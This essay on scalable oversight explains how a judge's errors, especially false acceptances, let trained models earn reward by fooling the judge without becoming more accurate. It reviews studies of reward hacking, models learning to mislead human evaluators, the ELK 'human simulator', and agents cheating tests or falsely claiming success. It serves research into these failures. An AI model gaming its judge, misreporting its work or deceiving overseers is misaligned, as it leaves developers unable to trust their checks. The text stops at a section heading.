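# Oversight schemes whose failure also disables the means of noticing it

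## How a judge's verdicts train an AI system

Overseeing an AI system means checking what it produces and correcting it when the results are bad. Much of this happens during training, often through a judge (a person or a second AI model) that reads the system's answers and scores them. The scores guide the training, and on many tasks they are also the only evidence anyone has that the answers are right. If a wrong answer convinces the judge, it earns a high score and the training produces more answers like it. Because the developers rely on the same scores to detect problems, the system seems to them to be improving.

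Since 2018, researchers have proposed several ways to get trustworthy verdicts from a judge who knows less than the system does. It is less clear whether those proposals also give anyone a way to notice the judge's mistakes.

### Training by reward

Suppose a company wants a language model to write reports for city councils, and one council asks whether it should charge cars for entering the centre. The model writes four reports, and a reader scores each one out of ten. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine what it writes, to make reports like the high scorers more likely and reports like the low scorers less likely. The company repeats this with thousands of questions. This method is called reinforcement learning. The model in training is the *policy*, the reader is the *judge*, and the score is the *reward*.

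A common version of the algorithm compares each answer only with the other answers to the same question. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it for its reasoning model, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes: the policy wrote 16 answers to each question, and answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, received a push of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If the four council reports score 8, 6, 6 and 4, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation about 1.4, so the pushes are +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The formula uses only the scores and no facts about traffic or the city, so a report that earned its 8 with an invented figure gets the same push as one that earned it by sound analysis.

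This already happens in report writing. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small open model to search the web and write long research reports. One AI model drew up a list of weighted criteria for each question, and another, GPT-4.1-mini, acted as judge and marked the report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. The reward was the weighted sum of the marks divided by the total of the positive weights. Suppose the council's question has two criteria, "gives traffic counts from before and after a comparable charge" with weight 3 and "discusses poorer drivers" with weight 1. A report marked 1 on the first and 0.5 on the second gets (3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 4, or 0.875. Other systems add up the weights in the same way but let the judge answer only true or false on each criterion, as *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes.

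Splitting the score up like this makes it more consistent. It does not tell the judge whether the traffic counts are real.

### Tasks with an answer key and tasks without one

Some tasks don't need a judge. A program can compare a model's answer to a sum with the correct one, or run the model's code against a set of tests. Correct answers that come from somewhere other than the judge are called an *answer key*, or *ground truth*. DeepSeek trained the first version of its reasoning model entirely on such checks. A rule compared the final number in each maths answer with the known solution, and a compiler ran the model's programs on prepared test cases. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Even answer keys have gaps, since a set of tests rarely covers everything a program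 might do wrong.

The council's question has no answer key. It will take some years to see whether the charge cuts traffic, and even then the council may not be able to separate its effect from that of a new tram line. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by where a training signal could come from. An algorithm can score a game of Go, and a human can recognise good driving. But they argued that a single person cannot judge economic policy or scientific progress, and that long-run results come too slowly to learn from.

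A task without an answer key can still be easy to judge. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, call a task "crisp" when experts can verify success and "fuzzy" when the criteria are unclear. Spotting a bus in a photograph is fuzzy in this sense, because nobody can write down exactly what makes something a bus, yet people do it reliably. They worry about a narrower class, fuzzy tasks on which human judgement errs in a consistent direction. Their example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed light must travel through. Expert opinion favoured it until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 dislodged the idea.

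Developers therefore use judges mostly on tasks where they cannot check the verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) remark in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that if correct labels existed, developers would simply train on them. Their examples of tasks without labels include summarizing very long documents and open-ended research.

### Human feedback and AI feedback

The judge can be a person. No person can read every answer in a long training run, so people usually score or compare a sample of answers, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those opinions. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explain that the reward model learns from the user what to aim for, while the policy, the system being trained, learns how to achieve it. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

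In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model replaces the human judge, in large part because it costs less. Many developers now use this method for tasks without an answer key, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a general shift from automatic checks in maths and code to AI judges with lists of weighted criteria. A single system can combine the methods. For everyday requests, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, using preferences from an earlier model of its own that compared each pair four times, in random order. It used rewards of this kind only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage, because it had found that more steps could lead the policy to exploit the reward model.

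*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 19 AI judges rank research reports. GPT-4.1 picked the better of two reports in 92% of 160 pairs. It put three reports in the right order 47% of the time and four reports 33% of the time, where guessing would give 17% and 4%. That is much better than chance but far from a reliable answer key. These scores measure agreement with other AI judges, which produced the reference rankings using detailed criteria that the tested judges did not have. Annotators who held doctorates or were studying for them then removed the cases where they disagreed completely with the AI scores.

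*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that changing the judge while keeping the criteria fixed produces a noticeably different trained model.

### How a judge goes wrong

In the council's report, the policy misreads a table and writes that a similar charge in another city cut traffic by 40%, when the true figure was 14%. The reader finds the report persuasive and gives it a 9. This is a *false acceptance*, in which the judge approves a wrong answer. Another report gets the figure right and concludes that the charge will do little, but the reader finds it unhelpful and gives it a 3. This is a *false rejection*. Statisticians call these errors false positives and false negatives.

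It matters whether such mistakes are random. A tired reader who misses the misread table on Monday might catch it on Tuesday, and averaging several readings will shrink errors of that sort. But a reader who believes any figure that comes with a citation will miss it again on Tuesday. This is a *systematic error*, a mistake the judge makes every time it meets the same kind of case. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors, which depend only on whether the answer is right or wrong, from systematic errors, which depend on the question and on what the answer contains. The rate of random errors therefore stays constant throughout training, while the rate of systematic errors can change as the policy learns to trigger or avoid them.

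Training can turn a judge's rare mistake into a common one. Suppose that at the start two reports in a hundred cite a ministry study that does not exist, and the reader always believes them. This blind spot lets only two bad reports through, so the reader's measured accuracy would look good. But those two reports score well, so training makes reports like them more common. After enough rounds, most reports may cite nonexistent ministry studies, and the reader, whose habits have not changed, would be wrong most of the time.

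Asking the judge again and combining its verdicts helps only a little. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested AI judges on research reports and coding work and found that majority voting gave consistent but diminishing gains. Kenton and colleagues had their AI judge vote eight times on every answer and rewarded the average, but the policy still learned to exploit the judge when no second AI system argued against the answers. Sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, shows why training reinforces such errors. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) gives it as the standard example because the rule is simple and earns reward on a great many questions.

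*Reward hacking* occurs when a policy gains reward by exploiting the judge's errors without doing the task any better. The term also covers tampering with the program that records the score. The policy need not intend to deceive, because training strengthens whatever scored well. Leike and colleagues reproduce a case from Atari video games in which researchers froze a learned reward model and trained a new player against it. The reward according to the model climbed while the player's actual game score collapsed. The collapse was visible because the game keeps its own score, separate from the reward model. In report writing, Shao and colleagues mention policies that copy retrieved text word for word to make their citations look exact. Their system responds by adding criteria that penalise the copying, which works when the model writing the criteria identifies the behaviour as a trick.

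### Three proposals for weak judges

The problem gets worse as the policy improves. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a big report on public policy or scientific experiments. Readers who do not understand the science cannot give feedback that makes the report more correct. *Scalable oversight* is the search for ways for a weaker judge to supervise a stronger system. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to a handful of earlier papers, three of which appeared in 2018 and still shape the field.

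*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method in which two AI systems answer a question and then take turns arguing before a human judge, who picks the winner. If an answer contains a flaw too subtle for the judge to find alone, the opponent is expected to point it out. This relies on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

In *amplification*, described by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the results into an answer that neither the person nor the model could have reached alone. The next version of the model learns to reproduce such answers, and the cycle repeats with the improved model.

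Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modeling*, in which people train AI helpers on narrow tasks they can judge unaided, then use those helpers to evaluate the next, more capable system. In one of their examples, which is close to the council's report, a user judging an AI-written research paper relies on another AI system trained to check whether the experiments were done properly and whether the paper reflects the results. Their approach assumes that for many tasks evaluating a result is easier than producing it.

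### One verdict, two jobs

In all of these arrangements, whether the judge reads alone or with help, the verdict has two uses. It serves as the reward for the answer, which changes the policy. It also counts toward the average score, and the company takes a rise in that average as evidence that the reports are getting better, and may tell the council so.

With an answer key, researchers can train a system on a judge's verdicts and check those verdicts independently. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics for their 2026 experiments for this reason. They trained their policy on an AI judge's verdicts and used the correct answers only to measure how often the judge was fooled. The company writing reports for councils has no answer key. If its average score rises from 6 to 9, the scores can't show whether the reports have become more accurate or more convincing to the judge.

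A developer can at least test the trained system with a different judge. DR Tulu's average over four public test sets rose from 53.9 to 65.6 with reward training, and those test sets have their own criteria, which people wrote or verified. This is better than reusing the training judge, and it can expose a trick that works on only one model. But at least one of the four sets also relies on an AI judge, and a test judge that shares the training judge's weakness will pass the same bad reports. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* has a similar limit. According to its subtitle, this kind of training is robust to erroneous rewards, which, if right, would support using inexpensive judges. But the paper treats a stronger AI model's verdicts as correct when it evaluates those judges, so an error that both models make would count as a correct verdict.

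A *detector* is anything that can reveal the judge's mistakes without relying on the judge's verdict. In physics, experiments played this role by showing that the aether theory was wrong. When the same reader both rewards an AI's report on a traffic charge and vouches for its accuracy, there may be nothing to reveal an error.

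## Why a judge's mistake leaves no record

The company that writes reports for city councils keeps a log of its training. For simplicity, suppose the reader now either approves a report, for a reward of 1, or rejects it, for a reward of 0. Each line of the log holds a question, a report and a verdict. The log doesn't record whether the report was right, because only the reader checked it.

### One equation, two unknowns

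Three quantities determine the average reward. The accuracy, $a$, is the share of reports that are right. The true-acceptance rate, $t$, is the share of right reports that the reader approves, and the false-acceptance rate, $f$, is the share of wrong reports that the reader approves. Right reports contribute $t \cdot a$ to the average and wrong ones contribute $f \cdot (1-a)$, so the average reward is

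$$R = t\,a + f\,(1-a)$$

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty judges and automatic checks, uses the same relation for a single answer.

Suppose the reader approves 95% of right reports throughout training. At the start, 60% of the reports are right and the reader approves 20% of the wrong ones, so out of 1,000 reports the reader approves 570 right and 80 wrong ones, for an average reward of 0.65. By the end, the average has risen to 0.875. This could mean that accuracy has risen to 90% and the reader still approves 20% of wrong reports, or that accuracy has dropped to 50% and the reader now approves 80% of them. The company will probably conclude that accuracy is 90%.

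| Per 1,000 reports | Accuracy | False-acceptance rate | Right and approved | Wrong and approved | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 60% | 20% | 570 | 80 | 0.65 |
| End, if the reports improved | 90% | 20% | 855 | 20 | 0.875 |
| End, if the reader was fooled | 50% | 80% | 475 | 400 | 0.875 |

Solving the equation for $f$ gives $(0.875 - 0.95a)/(1-a)$, which is a possible rate for every accuracy $a$ from zero up to about 92%. The log therefore rules out only accuracies above that.

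An outside checker could quickly tell whether accuracy is 90% or 50% by comparing a few dozen approved reports with traffic records. At 90% accuracy, about 2 in every 100 approved reports are wrong, and at 50%, about 46 are. Sending the same reports back to the reader would not help, because the reader has already approved them all.

The company could instead measure the reader's false-acceptance rate before training, using questions with known answers, and put that number into the equation. But the number would only describe how the reader handles the early policy's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge, working without reference answers, that caught 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers and only 17% of a stronger model's. That is a rise in $f$ from 32% to 83%, nearly the change in the worked example. The rise was between different models, not during one training run, and they note that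 nobody has yet measured the effect directly in training. Still, researchers with an answer key have seen reward rise while accuracy fell, so the bad outcome is possible in practice.

### Why false acceptances are the dangerous errors

When the reader wrongly rejects a good report, the average reward drops and the company's system looks worse than it is, which gives people a reason to investigate. One group that Gupta and Joshi cite found that 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by an automatic checker were right. The same group had a small second model review each answer the checker rejected, which raised the trained system's accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points. Gupta and Joshi point out that the study did not report how many wrong answers the second model let through.

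Nobody sets up an appeal process for answers that passed. A false acceptance raises the average score, pleases the customer, and makes similar reports more common in the next round. *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, a 2026 paper on testing reward checks for loopholes, calls this a "silent false positive". This can happen without the policy seeing how the judge works, as long as it submits answers and receives rewards many times.

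Egashira and colleagues showed that the two errors have different effects by building faults into an otherwise perfect checker. They trained small models on long decimal sums, where the right answer is always known. In one run the checker rejected every right answer written in English. Progress was slow at first, but one model learned to answer in Chinese and the other learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector, and both then got better at the sums. In another run the checker approved any answer within a set margin of the right one. By about step 50 it was approving nearly every wrong answer. Because almost every answer earned the full reward, the models had little left to learn from, and their accuracy stalled below the level reached with a fault-free checker.

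They then shrank the margin so that the checker approved near misses on only one side of the right answer. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start of training but produced worse models, probably because the reward now steadily pushed their answers in one direction. A judge that starts with a lower error rate can therefore be worse to train on.

It is less certain how much worse false acceptances are than false rejections in general. Gupta and Joshi report a code-writing experiment in which two faulty checkers had the same gap between $t$ and $f$. The model scored 20.8 with clean rewards, 16.0 when most of the faults were false rejections, and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. The difference between the two faulty checkers is fairly small. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) warns that its results, from one training run per judge, do not establish that false acceptances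 are intrinsically more harmful.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained small models for 400 steps on programming tests that pass certain wrong programs every time. The amount of reward going to wrong programs stayed flat, and the models still improved. Gupta and Joshi conclude from such results that the damage depends mostly on whether the policy can find the judge's mistake and reproduce it. A model writing persuasive prose for a human reader may have more chances to do that than a small model writing short programs, but this is a guess, and these experiments used code and arithmetic, not prose.

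False rejections can also go unnoticed when false acceptances accompany them. If the reader dislikes reports that predict a traffic charge will do little and approves reports that predict a large effect, training will replace true but unwelcome conclusions with welcome ones, and the average reward will rise.

### Why asking the reader again does not help

Averaging reduces random errors, such as the tired reader's on Monday and Tuesday, but not systematic ones. If a reader has a 20% chance of approving each wrong report, independently on every reading, a majority vote over nine readings lowers the false-acceptance rate to about 2%. Suppose instead that the reader always believes invented ministry studies but rejects every other wrong report. If a fifth of the wrong reports cite such a study, the false-acceptance rate is 20% after one reading and still 20% after nine. The nine verdicts on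 each report will be unanimous, which the company may well take as a sign of confidence.

Using nine different judges is better than using one judge nine times, but the gain is smaller than it looks, because judges often miss the same errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading AI judges provide about as much information as two independent ones.

Training averages over thousands of updates, so the effects of random errors largely cancel out. In one experiment in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions in a maths set, and a model's accuracy still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But a different model collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 30%.

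*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, adds that a procedure that consults a person can avoid the person's systematic errors only by asking a different question.

### How training finds the weak spot

The reader's blind spot for ministry studies can produce the bad ending in the worked example. At the start, 80 of the 400 wrong reports cite an invented study, and the reader approves those 80 and rejects the rest. A right report earns 0.95 on average, because the reader turns down one in twenty. A report with an invented study always earns 1, so training favours inventing a study over doing the research. By the end, 400 of the 500 wrong reports cite an invented study, and the false-acceptance rate has risen from 20% to 80%. The rate depends on which mistakes the policy makes as well as on the reader.

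Training removes the mistakes the reader catches, because those get no reward, so the remaining errors are the ones the reader misses. Training also makes each verdict a weaker signal of whether a report is right. At the start, a right report gets on average 0.75 more reward than a wrong one ($t - f$, or 0.95 − 0.20). When the reader approves 80% of wrong reports, the gap is 0.15.

The AI Security Institute's post examines a common assumption, that people are wrong on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions. That fraction only makes sense relative to some collection of questions. Experts who are wrong on 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet can be wrong most of the time on the questions a trained system produces, because those may come mostly from that 1%. The post is about debate, where the two AI systems influence which questions reach the judge, but the arithmetic doesn't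 depend on that.

A reader of the post asked how anyone could determine $\varepsilon$ by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers to compare with. One reply suggested paying teams of experts to spend more time answering a sample of the questions. This requires knowing which collection to sample from, which is hard, as the reply acknowledged. The other suggestion was to increase the amount of human error the procedure tolerates until it stops making progress on the task, then lower that amount slightly. This shows how much caution is possible without halting progress, which may not be how much is needed.

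### Asking the system what it knows

Even if the reader cannot spot an invented study, the AI system may be able to, since its own parameters produced it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examined in *Eliciting latent knowledge* whether people could train a system to report such things, and found a version of the same problem.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of a vault that guards a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery, and people watch the room through a camera. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after each possible plan. People rate the forecasts, and the system carries out the plans whose forecasts look good. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. Its forecast would look just as good as that of a plan that kept the diamond safe. But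 the predictor could hardly have made a correct forecast without representing the swap or the tampering somewhere in its internal state. So Christiano and colleagues consider training a second part, the reporter, to read that state and answer plain questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

People can only train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer, for instance when a weak AI runs the vault and its plans are easy to follow. Two quite different reporters would do well on those cases:

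- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal state into terms people understand and reports what is there.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the same video, and reports that.

The translator and the simulator give the same answer whenever the person's belief is correct. They therefore have the same loss, the score that training is meant to minimise, and the training data provide no reason to prefer the translator. They disagree only when a plan fools people. If the diamond has been replaced with a fake, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is there.

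Any systematic labelling mistake in real data favours the simulator over the translator. Suppose people label 10,000 easy cases and get five wrong. The simulator copies all five mistakes and scores perfectly, while the translator loses marks on those five cases because it answers correctly.

For the company, the easy cases might be cities that already have a traffic charge and good traffic counts. A policy that reports what happened and one that reports what the reader would believe could score equally well on all of them. So adding an answer key for the easy questions is useful, but it does not by itself fix the hard ones.

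Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about labelling mistakes than about the tie, because the tie remains even when every label is correct. For the mistakes, they suggested penalising an answer only when people are confident that it is worse than an alternative, training an AI critic to point out how people might be mistaken, and rechecking the few examples that influence the reporter most. They do not claim that training would produce the simulator, only that it is not obvious which reporter would emerge. Their method is to look for any plausible situation in which a training plan fails, so their argument shows that the failure is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is.

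The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses proposals for breaking the tie, including one to reward reporters whose answers vary more when the predictor's state varies. The counterexample is a simulator that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that would fit the video, then describes it. Its answers vary a great deal but still contain only what a person could have believed. Later experiments, such as those in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023), search a model's internal activity for patterns that track the truth instead of using a reporter's answers.

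### Failing while confident

Bowkis and colleagues extend the problem to AI safety research. They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research into whether the next AI system is safe. This research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming themselves, so their argument does not involve sabotage.

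Such a programme could fail to find any way of making the next system safe, in which case the researchers would know they had failed and could decide not to release the system. Bowkis and colleagues write about a different failure, in which the research looks compelling but contains serious errors that nobody has noticed, so the researchers are confident that they have succeeded.

Human research also contains unnoticed errors, but the paper gives several reasons why AI agents' errors may be harder to catch. The main one is the selection effect described above. Developers train the agents on human approval, so the errors that remain will resemble the ones people don't spot. Agents will also make some mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file scheming_test.py, which would reveal the test to the system being tested.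 Agents may eventually rely on arguments that people cannot follow. They also produce a lot of research quickly, and reviewers in a hurry miss more errors. If agents also design the measures of safety, a flaw in one measure will spread to all the later research that tries to improve scores on it.

The evidence for this is partial. Bowkis and colleagues cite company figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Testers could measure these rates because any claim of success on an impossible task is false. The figures show that agents produce misleading work, but not that reviewers would miss it on harder questions. Bowkis and colleagues also say that many such errors are fairly easy to catch at present. Their claim that AI research could end up with more errors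 than human research after review is a prediction.

The other problem the paper describes applies even when every study is sound. A researcher might think there is an even chance that the next system is scheming, then read ten papers whose results would each be half as likely if it were scheming as if it were not. If the ten results are independent, the chance of scheming drops to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. If all ten depend on one shared assumption, so that they either all hold or all fail, they count as a single piece of evidence and the chance is still 1 in 3. The paper's example of such an assumption is a particular theory of why AI assistants behave as they do.

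The agents may share weights, training data and the biases of the same reward model. The reviewers also share biases, which *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues) identifies as a source of systematic error in scalable oversight. Some of the links are easy to see, such as two papers using the same technique, but others may be unknown to everybody. An agent could pick out the few most important papers to simplify the sum, but the result would then depend on that agent's judgement. The council reader has the same problem on a smaller scale, since ten approvals are little better evidence than one if the approvers share a blind spot.

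### Whether later experience corrects the errors

Bowkis and colleagues think that in most fields, wrong answers eventually get found out. If a council introduces the charge and traffic drops by 14% instead of the promised 40%, somebody will notice, and the company will hear about it. Physicists held mistaken beliefs for decades, but physics still advanced because people built on each hypothesis, and the wrong ones eventually gave wrong predictions. Bowkis and colleagues think this process works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify.

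So the reply works for claims that somebody will test, without too much expense or harm, before much depends on them, such as a promised 40% cut in traffic. It probably doesn't work for a claim about the charge's effect on the city's economy over thirty years. Even for the traffic claim, the correction comes from observed traffic rather than the log, and it arrives after the reader's verdicts have already trained the policy.

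Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) explains why AI safety may be an especially bad case. Direct feedback is often dangerous, and the safer alternatives are often indirect. Giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works but may kill them, while testing it in a dish harms nobody but may not predict what it does in a body. Developers trying to make AI systems more capable have many options between these extremes. They can train a trading system with pretend money, then with real money, and learn something each time at a limited cost. Research ideas also eventually affect scores on standard tests. But nobody can release a dangerous superintelligent system, watch the catastrophe, and then correct its training. The safe substitute would be to reward research that looks good to human evaluators, which would make training depend on a judge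 again.

The disagreement is largely about how much people can learn from weaker systems. A commenter on Griffin's note observed that AI progress has been fast but continuous, with smaller gaps between successive models. If that lasts, each generation gives fairly good evidence about the next, and people can learn from experience and correct errors while the consequences are still small. Griffin lists as an open question how much work on present systems will carry over to superhuman ones.

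In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith expects trouble mostly with conceptual research, which people can check only by thinking about it. But he also expects automated experimental work to help a great deal with that research, partly by testing oversight methods.

Such tests need questions that are hard for the judge but whose answers someone else knows. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having a layperson judge tasks that only a specialist can mark, or using finished research projects whose results came out after the AI system's training data ends.

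## Training against a single judge: experiments and one product release

In the simplest kind of training, one judge reads each answer without a second AI system to point out flaws. Researchers who hold back an answer key can track how the judge's mistakes change as the model gets better at earning approval. In April 2025, OpenAI discovered a mistake of this kind without an answer key, after releasing the model it had trained.

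### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Measuring a human judge's errors takes many human verdicts, which are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of people, called it the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to predict its choices. They then optimised a policy against one proxy at a time and had the gold model score the same answers.

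They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n sampling*. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest, without any change to the policy's parameters. The company that writes council reports could do this by generating 1,000 reports on the traffic charge and sending the one the reward model scores highest. The larger $n$ is, the more likely the reward model is to overrate the selected report.

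With both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. Anyone who saw only the proxy score would have had no reason to stop optimizing.

To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of how hard they had optimised. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-n it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 when $n$ is 1,000. Writing $d$ for its square root, they fitted the gold score $R$ with

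$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The first formula is for best-of-n and the second for reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. Moving away from the original policy at first improves the answers at a rate set by $\alpha$, but the benefit per unit of distance shrinks as the distance grows, at a rate set by $\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the best-of-n gold score would peak at $d = 2.5$ and return to its starting value at $d = 5$. With reinforcement learning, the benefit per unit of distance shrinks with the logarithm of the distance, so the decline takes longer to set in.

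They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold score the policy could reach at a given distance, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

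Random errors alone can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score. Choosing answers by the proxy then raises the gold score by only half a point for each point gained on the proxy, but never lowers it. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise was distributed differently or there was another kind of error. One possible explanation is systematic errors that the policy could find and repeat.

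Later work has made it clearer when to stop. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the divergence the developer allows. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, further optimisation brings no gain and risks a decline, and only more data will help. Data helps slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the ceiling by about 40%. A company without a gold model could use this rule to choose a stopping point, but it could not check whether it had chosen well.

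### Human judges with limited time

A reward model is easier to fool than a person, so these results don't prove that training can teach a policy to fool people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with 150 hours of human evaluation in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

The researchers used two tasks with answer keys. In the reading task, the model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by choosing between two options, and wrote an argument for its choice. Groups of three to five people, working without time limits, had determined the right answers. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, and the key was a set of tests, 34 on average. The researchers hired 35 evaluators for the reading task, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them three minutes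 per question. For the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

The models were small, with 7 billion parameters each. For the reading task, the researchers trained one version with a task-specific reward model and another with a general reward model built from public preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI answers. In a pilot study for the programming task, evaluators had written only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

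| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | False acceptances before | False acceptances after | Evaluators' overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The abstract gives the increases in false acceptances as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, the evaluators became about 60% more likely to approve a wrong answer in those two settings. The answers barely became more accurate. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance.

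Wen and colleagues noticed all this because they had the correct answers. The evaluators didn't notice, even though they earned more for correct judgements and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds versus 540). Depending on the setting, between 71% and 90% of them made more errors when judging the trained model, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people.

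On the reading task, the trained model still invented evidence, but its inventions became more plausible and its arguments more consistent. On the programming task, its wrong programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests. One evaluator was certain a program was correct after it passed four tests, but it passed only 26.8% of the tests in the answer key. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who check a few examples by hand could make the same mistake.

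Training the models on the answer key instead improved accuracy, and false acceptances rose much less, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. Reading the model's internal activity to catch the wrong programs worked little better than guessing, although a similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### The dispute over the reading experiment

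In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question how far these findings apply to ordinary training. They reran the reading experiment with the general reward model and, as in the original, reward rose while accuracy slipped. Accuracy in the original had fallen from about 52% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing. They then noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

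This led them to the code, which cut every story off after 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o check the examples, and it judged that in 86–88% of them the shortened story didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story, so it couldn't check whether the policy was right. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and training could improve little except how convincing the arguments sounded.

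They fixed the setup by giving both models the full story, switching to a newer policy model that could read longer texts, and having it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward went up. When they kept the newer model but again cut the stories short for the policy and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the policy learned so little, but the drop in accuracy also depended on the older model or the way it was prompted.

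Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so nobody has measured whether people would approve more wrong answers from the repaired model. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have learned to make its wrong answers more persuasive. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not retrain that model.

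They report that the original researchers consider the missing information a deliberate part of the design, because real evaluators who are short of time can't check everything either. But the 2024 paper does not mention it and presents its training as standard practice.

People did approve more of that model's wrong answers, and the critique doesn't change that measurement. It does weaken the claim that ordinary training causes this. The flawed setup is closest to a task in which the policy can't find the right answer and the judge can't check it. A report on how a traffic charge will affect a city's economy over thirty years might be such a task, but a question about a story that both have read is not. Other evidence doesn't depend on the disputed code, including the run in which Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a policy against an AI judge without an opponent.

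### A reward signal from ChatGPT's users

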